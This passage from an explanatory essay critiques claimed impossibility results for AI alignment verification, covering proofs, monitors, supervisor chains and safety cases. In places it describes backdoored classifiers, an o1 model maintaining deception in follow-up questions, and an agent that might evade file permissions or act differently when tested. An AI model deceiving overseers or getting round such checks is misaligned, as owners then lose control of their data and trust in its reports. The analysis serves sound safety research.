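Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) applies a similar argument to language models. It describes a "language model" that simulates a machine, writes a harmless sentence after each step, and writes a violent one if the machine halts. Therefore, no procedure can tell, for every language model and prompt, whether the model will ever advocate violence.

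The post's conclusion that preventing language models from advocating violence is mathematically impossible does not follow, because preventing something in one model is different from predicting it in every model. Anyone can make the model in the proof harmless by removing the violent sentence from its code. A developer could also restrict a model to sentences from an approved list. That would make the model much less useful, and compiling the list would require judgement about what advocates violence, but neither difficulty is related to the halting problem.

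The post accepts that most alignment researchers aim to reduce the risk of bad behaviour, not to rule it out in every circumstance. Its argument therefore applies to claims to have a perfect test for all models, not to the ordinary aim of making one model safer.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safety becomes harder to verify as it becomes more important. More capable systems can do more damage, so people will tolerate fewer errors. At 1,000 decisions a second, a system with one catastrophic failure per billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. Yao presents five mathematical barriers to reaching the required reliability, of which the difficulty of verification is the best supported.

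Suppose a system's input is *m* bits long, and its error rate is the fraction of inputs on which it acts unsafely. One unsafe input gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so a tolerance ε below 2⁻ᵐ allows none. Yao proves that deciding whether the error rate is at most ε is coNP-complete for every such ε. Problems in coNP have short certificates for "no" answers, and here the certificate is a single unsafe input. The proof takes a logical formula with *m* variables and builds a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is therefore safe on every input if and only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

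Yao then claims that a practical tolerance, such as one failure in a billion, falls within this hard region for any sufficiently complex system. In fact, it does so only for systems with inputs of at most 29 bits, because 10⁻⁹ is below 2⁻ᵐ only when *m* is at most 29. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs, few enough to test every one. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't cover this tolerance, and testing random inputs can give an estimate of the error rate. About three billion tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, provided later inputs come from the same distribution.

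Yao replies that a capable system with bad aims will look for the rare inputs on which it can do harm, so average rates are not very reassuring. This is a good reason to want a guarantee for every input, and the theorem shows that such a guarantee can be hard to obtain. But the theorem concerns the hardest cases in an infinite family of systems, and a developer who designs a system to be easy to verify may never encounter one.

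The geometric barrier is the claim that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so training almost never finds one. Yao's proof assumes that the *safety margin*, the distance from the nearest input to a dangerous decision, changes continuously with the weights. But if a network's margin is larger than required, continuity implies that small changes to its weights leave it safe. The safe networks around it then fill a region with positive volume, which contradicts the theorem. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. This also counts against the theorem, because the chance of drawing even one safe policy would be zero if the safe set had zero volume.

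Yao tries to extend the geometric result from perfect safety to small error rates, but the proof wrongly treats the systems that meet a looser tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one. Loosening the tolerance can only add systems, so the volume of nearly safe systems cannot be inferred from a proof that perfectly safe ones have zero volume.

Another theorem states that for any list of alignment techniques, some system remains unsafe whichever technique we apply. A simple counterexample is the technique that replaces every system with one that does nothing, because the replacement is safe, though useless as a backup program.

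Yao also argues that a cryptographic backdoor could survive attempts to make a system safe. In Yao's construction, about half of all inputs cause a catastrophe, and a secret key determines which ones. Ten random tests would miss this less than once in a thousand times. A backdoor that responds to only one secret input would be far harder to find. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its outputs will reveal. Owners therefore have good reason not to rely on tests alone if the supplier may be dishonest.

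Yao's other barriers concern learning from data, storing safety rules, and the effects of training. Yao writes out proofs for two of the theorems about them, but both need strong assumptions. The first shows that if perfectly safe systems have zero probability to begin with, no finite amount of data leads a learner to one. Yao justifies that assumption partly by the geometric result. In the second, Yao counts the functions a system could compute and concludes that safe ones are extremely rare. This assumes that only one function is safe, but many different backup programs never delete the original. Yao only sketches proofs of the remaining theorems, one of which is that learning to avoid rare disasters takes more examples than anyone can usually collect. This may be true of learning from examples, but the owner of the backup program can block delete commands without ever having lost a file.

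### Verifiers that only ask questions

Besides the NP-completeness of network verification, Agarwal relies on a second barrier, the limits of what finitely many queries can reveal. But in Agarwal's own example, where a classifier with threshold θ counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05, a verifier that cannot read θ can simply query the input 0.05. The classifier outputs 1 there exactly when θ is below 0.05, so this one query gives the right verdict for every θ except 0.05 itself, where the verifier wrongly rejects.

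Agarwal calculates that a sound verifier with *n* queries must miss a range of aligned classifiers at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide. With nine evenly spaced queries, it misses all those with θ between 0 and 0.05. But Agarwal fixes the queries before choosing the line between aligned and misaligned, whereas a verifier normally has the specification and can choose its queries to suit it. The bound therefore measures how much a verifier misses when its queries are chosen without the specification.

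According to Agarwal, the two barriers are independent, so the second would remain even if P equalled NP. But the second barrier does not affect verifiers that read the weights. If P equalled NP, such a verifier could give the right answer in polynomial time for every ReLU network and property that the NP-completeness result covers.

Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A sound tool that calculates ranges layer by layer could certify the property for 49% of the region, but not for 64% or more. An exact check is possible, because the 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces and the network is linear on each. Checking the corners of every piece is enough. The gap therefore comes from the tool's imprecision and doesn't confirm, as Agarwal says it does, that complete verification is impossible. A more precise tool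 is worth using on a network this small.

### Systems that modify themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita asks whether anyone can know in advance that a safe system will still be safe after it changes itself. The paper represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns each program into its successor. What the successor computes can depend only on what the present program computes, not on how its code is written. This restriction excludes many real updates, which edit the code's text.

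Theorem 7 considers programs whose safety status stays the same after one modification, meaning that both versions are safe or both are unsafe. It states that no procedure decides which programs these are, under three conditions:

- a program that never returns anything counts as unsafe;
- the successor of such a program is also unsafe;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The short proof applies Rice's theorem, since keeping the same safety status is a semantic property here and the conditions ensure that some programs have it and some don't. As stated, the result being proved doesn't cover prohibitions such as "never deletes the original", because a program that does nothing complies with them, but the proof is easy to adapt to that case.

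The paper then concludes that no procedure can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will have a safe successor, but its own example shows that this doesn't follow. There, "safe" means returning a value for every input, and the successor returns the original program's value on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. No successor is safe, so a procedure that always predicts an unsafe successor is always right. Theorem 7 still holds, but only because it is undecidable whether the first program is safe.

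The conclusion is correct for some other rules. Suppose version 1 of the backup program prints a number *e* and stops, and the rule produces a version 2 that simulates machine number *e* and deletes the original if that machine halts. Version 1 is safe whatever *e* is, but no procedure can decide for every *e* whether version 2 is safe.

The paper's broader claim, that lasting certification is possible only for systems that eventually stop changing what they compute, is too strong. A backup program whose disk commands all pass through a fixed checker could add a new compression method every night, and one certificate would still cover every version. The paper acknowledges that restricting which modifications a system may make can avoid Theorem 7, though this somewhat limits self-improvement. Whether lasting certification is possible therefore depends on which changes the system can make.

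### Chains of supervisors

The paper's Theorem 8 states that a chain of AI systems, each supervising the one below it, cannot give an unconditional guarantee. The theorem assumes that every supervisor can perform any computation and modifies itself in a way that meets the conditions of Theorem 7. Each supervisor's future reliability is then as undecidable as that of the system below it, and nothing checks the supervisor at the top.

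The paper argues that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it supervises, because a weaker one sees only part of that system's behaviour. This is true of a supervisor that only tests the system on some inputs, but a supervisor can also read code or ask for evidence. In an interactive proof, a fast verifier can check claims it could not work out itself. The paper also does not explain why an adequate supervisor would have to modify itself.

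The paper's own discussion of proof-carrying code describes a suitable supervisor, a fast checker that lets the AI system act only when it supplies a valid proof. The checker can stay fixed and small, and the chain of supervisors ends with it, although, as the paper says, it will refuse some safe actions whose proofs are missing or too long. People still have to trust the checker without a further supervisor. The theorem's conclusion is right on this point, which applies to every certificate because every certificate has a trusted base.

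The paper warns that if a new version starts to act before its check has finished, it runs uncertified in the meantime. The remedy is to keep the old version running until the check ends.

### Building AI systems with proofs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro take the opposite position in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argue that people can control very powerful AI only by requiring proofs that software and hardware meet specified conditions. The proofs may be too hard for people to find, but an untrusted AI can search for them, and a simple program can check them. They also suggest extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about.

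Rice's theorem does not rule out this plan, because the plan rejects any program that comes without a proof. Löb's theorem does not rule it out either, as long as the checker is fixed and no AI has to prove its own logic sound. It remains unclear whether enough useful systems will have proofs of the properties people care about.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more general approach with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of showing that harm is impossible. For the backup program, the world model would describe the disks and the operating system,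 including what happens in a power cut, and the specification might require that a readable copy of every original exist at all times.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that a machine for making DNA never produces anything dangerous, for example, would require a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body. Nobody has such a model or can measure the present state of the world precisely enough to use one. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of what a system will do over short periods.

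Supporters of the programme, including Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, reply that they only ever meant guarantees relative to a model, as in other branches of engineering. A useful model can allow for a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen. If that range includes the real outcome, a system that is safe across the whole range is safe in reality.

This reply works well when a cautious model still permits useful actions. For example, if the disk holding the originals has no working write connection, the owner doesn't need to predict what the backup program will attempt. The reply works badly for a system that talks to people, because a model that allows for every possible reaction to a message would rule out almost every message. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for harms that depend on biology or human decisions. Even for computers, the model can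 be wrong, as Meltdown showed for seL4.

ARIA, a British government research agency, set up a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to develop tools for this approach. The proofs completed so far cover much less than the full plan. They concern individual pieces of software, mathematical results, or the behaviour of fairly small neural networks in narrow regions of inputs. None includes a model of the open world in which a general-purpose AI agent acts.

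### The gap between a specification and harm

Some researchers have tried to prove that no specification can fully capture harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, summarises ongoing work that treats harm and the specification as random quantities, O and I. The *entropy* H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about whether something is harmful. The *mutual information* I(O; I) measures how much knowing the specification reduces that uncertainty. According to Young's theorem, I(O; I) is always smaller than H(O) for any ambiguous, external concept.

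Young derives this from the *data processing inequality*, a standard result that processing data cannot add information about its source. That result alone allows the two numbers to be equal, and they are equal if the specification settles every case, as it does when "harm" means only that the original file is gone. Proving a strict inequality requires assuming that the specification leaves some cases unsettled. That assumption is reasonable for harm in general, but it is the same claim that the theorem was supposed to establish.

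Young proposes dividing the mutual information by the entropy to measure how well a system is aligned. A specification that forbids everything would score zero because it treats harmful and harmless actions alike, yet a system that follows it does no harm. The measure does not distinguish a specification that forbids too much, which would inconvenience the owner of the files, from one that permits too much, which could lead to the loss of the originals.

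Young also reports that even a simplified version of checking whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning is NP-complete. The proof turns each variable of a logical formula into an ambiguous term with two possible meanings, and each clause into a constraint on how the terms fit together. An AI system may therefore be unable to check quickly whether an arbitrary set of instructions has a consistent reading, though a short list of clear instructions need not cause this problem.

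The most useful part of Young's proposal does not depend on these theorems: physically limiting what a system can do, such as how fast a robot moves or how much force it applies, regardless of its software. A write-protect switch on the disk protects the original files in the same way. The switch guarantees only that nothing changes the disk, which is much less than "no harm", but the owner can check that guarantee.

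### A language-model agent that says it is safe

Suppose the owner replaces the backup program with an AI agent. A language model reads the task and the results of earlier commands, then writes the next command, and ordinary software carries it out. The owner asks whether the agent might ever delete an original, and the agent replies that it is safe and will never delete one.

The first question is which program the claim is about. A language model alone, with fixed weights and a maximum input length, is a finite function. If it picks words at random, we can treat the random numbers as part of the input. Whether it ever writes a particular command is therefore decidable in principle, but trying every input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text and room for 200,000 of them, the model has 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of full length.

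The agent is a different program. It can save notes in files, read them later and continue for as long as the owner lets it. Dale Schuurmans showed in 2023 that a language model with fixed weights can simulate a universal Turing machine if it has an external memory. We don't need this result for an agent that can write and run code, since it can run an interpreter.

| Program | What kind of machine it is | What follows for "never deletes the original" |
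|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | A finite function | Decidable in principle, with far too many inputs to try |
| Agent with limited storage | A finite machine | Decidable in principle for a given starting state, but possibly very slow |
| Agent with unlimited storage and steps | A universal machine | No procedure can decide it for every task someone might set |

The last row assumes that tasks can make the agent run any program with access to the originals. Every real agent has limited storage, so the second row is more accurate, but an exhaustive check is not feasible in either case. Rice's theorem is a good reason to doubt a supplier who claims to predict the agent's behaviour for every possible task. It does not show that this agent is unsafe or that nobody can make it safe.

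The next question is what the property means. An agent with command-line access can lose an original without using a delete command, for example by overwriting the file, moving it somewhere temporary, formatting the disk, or asking another program to do one of these things. The agent's reply leaves unclear which of these it counts as deleting. The owner could instead specify that the contents of the original disk never change.

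The agent has supplied no proof. It produced the sentence "I am safe" the way it produces its other text, by choosing likely words given its training and the conversation. It did not analyse its own weights to find out what it would do on every input. Developers also train models to respond helpfully and reassuringly, so an unsafe agent might well give the same answer.

An agent's statement that it is safe can still be weak evidence, depending on how much more often safe agents make it than unsafe ones. Suppose a safe agent always says that it is safe, and an unsafe one says so 85% of the time. An owner who was 90% confident in the agent before asking should be about 91% confident afterwards. If unsafe agents always say it too, the owner's confidence should stay at 90%.

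People can measure how often models make false denials, at least about behaviour they have already observed. Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that OpenAI's model o1, after acting deceptively in a test, kept up the deception in over 85% of follow-up questions. That result comes from an old model in artificial situations, so it does not give the rate for a current agent, but it does show that a denial may be almost worthless as evidence. An admission is stronger evidence because a safe agent has little reason to make one, although models sometimes make false admissions too.

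The owner can learn more from a reply that contains something to check. If the agent says that its account can only read the originals, the owner can look up the account's permissions. The claim to certify is then that no command from this account changes the original disk. The argument for that claim is about the operating system, so it covers every task and any number of steps without requiring anyone to understand the language model.

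This argument has its own trusted base. The operating system must enforce the permissions correctly, and the agent must not be able to obtain an administrator's password or exploit a flaw in the system. No other program or person may delete files at the agent's request. An agent could, for example, tell the owner that a folder of originals is safe to delete. The permissions do not ensure that the agent makes good backups, but the owner can check them by comparing each copy with its original.

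### What developers claim

AI developers usually support claims about safety with tests and judgements about risk, not proofs. Agarwal examines several published examples, including OpenAI's 2023 report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that such statements accurately describe the tests, but notes that they put no limit on what the model does outside them. A model could also be 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to such requests and still respond often.

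Some developers go further and publish a *safety case*, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning. Anthropic judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage to be very low but not completely negligible. The argument relied on evidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and was not capable enough to carry out complex sabotage undetected. The conclusion applies to one model in particular conditions.

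Rice's theorem doesn't refute a claim like that, because the developer doesn't claim to have a method that works for every program. Löb's theorem doesn't refute it either, because the argument doesn't depend on a system's proof of its own soundness. The theorems would be relevant if a developer claimed to have a test that is always right about every model, or a model that had proved its own reasoning reliable.

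A simpler result does apply. Passing a finite set of tests never rules out failure on other inputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends this result to systems that change. If testers try inputs 0 to *t* on version *t*, someone can write a series of versions in which version *t* behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others. Every version then passes its tests despite being unsafe. Testers could catch these versions by choosing inputs at random, but not versions that fail only on a few rare inputs.

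The relevant questions about an empirical claim are therefore statistical. If an agent completes 10,000 randomly chosen tasks without deleting an original, the owner can be 95% confident that it deletes one in fewer than about 3 tasks in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 300 deletions. The calculation assumes that real tasks resemble the tests and that the agent behaves the same in both. It fails if the agent can tell when it is being tested, or if the developer kept adjusting the agent until it passed those same tests.

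Agarwal recommends that a developer state which guarantee is missing, which inputs and specification the evidence covers, and what falls outside it. The backup agent's developer might report its failure rate on a described set of tasks, and separately certify that the agent's account cannot write to the original disk. The owner would then know that the permissions protect the files, and that the tests are evidence only about how well the agent does its job.
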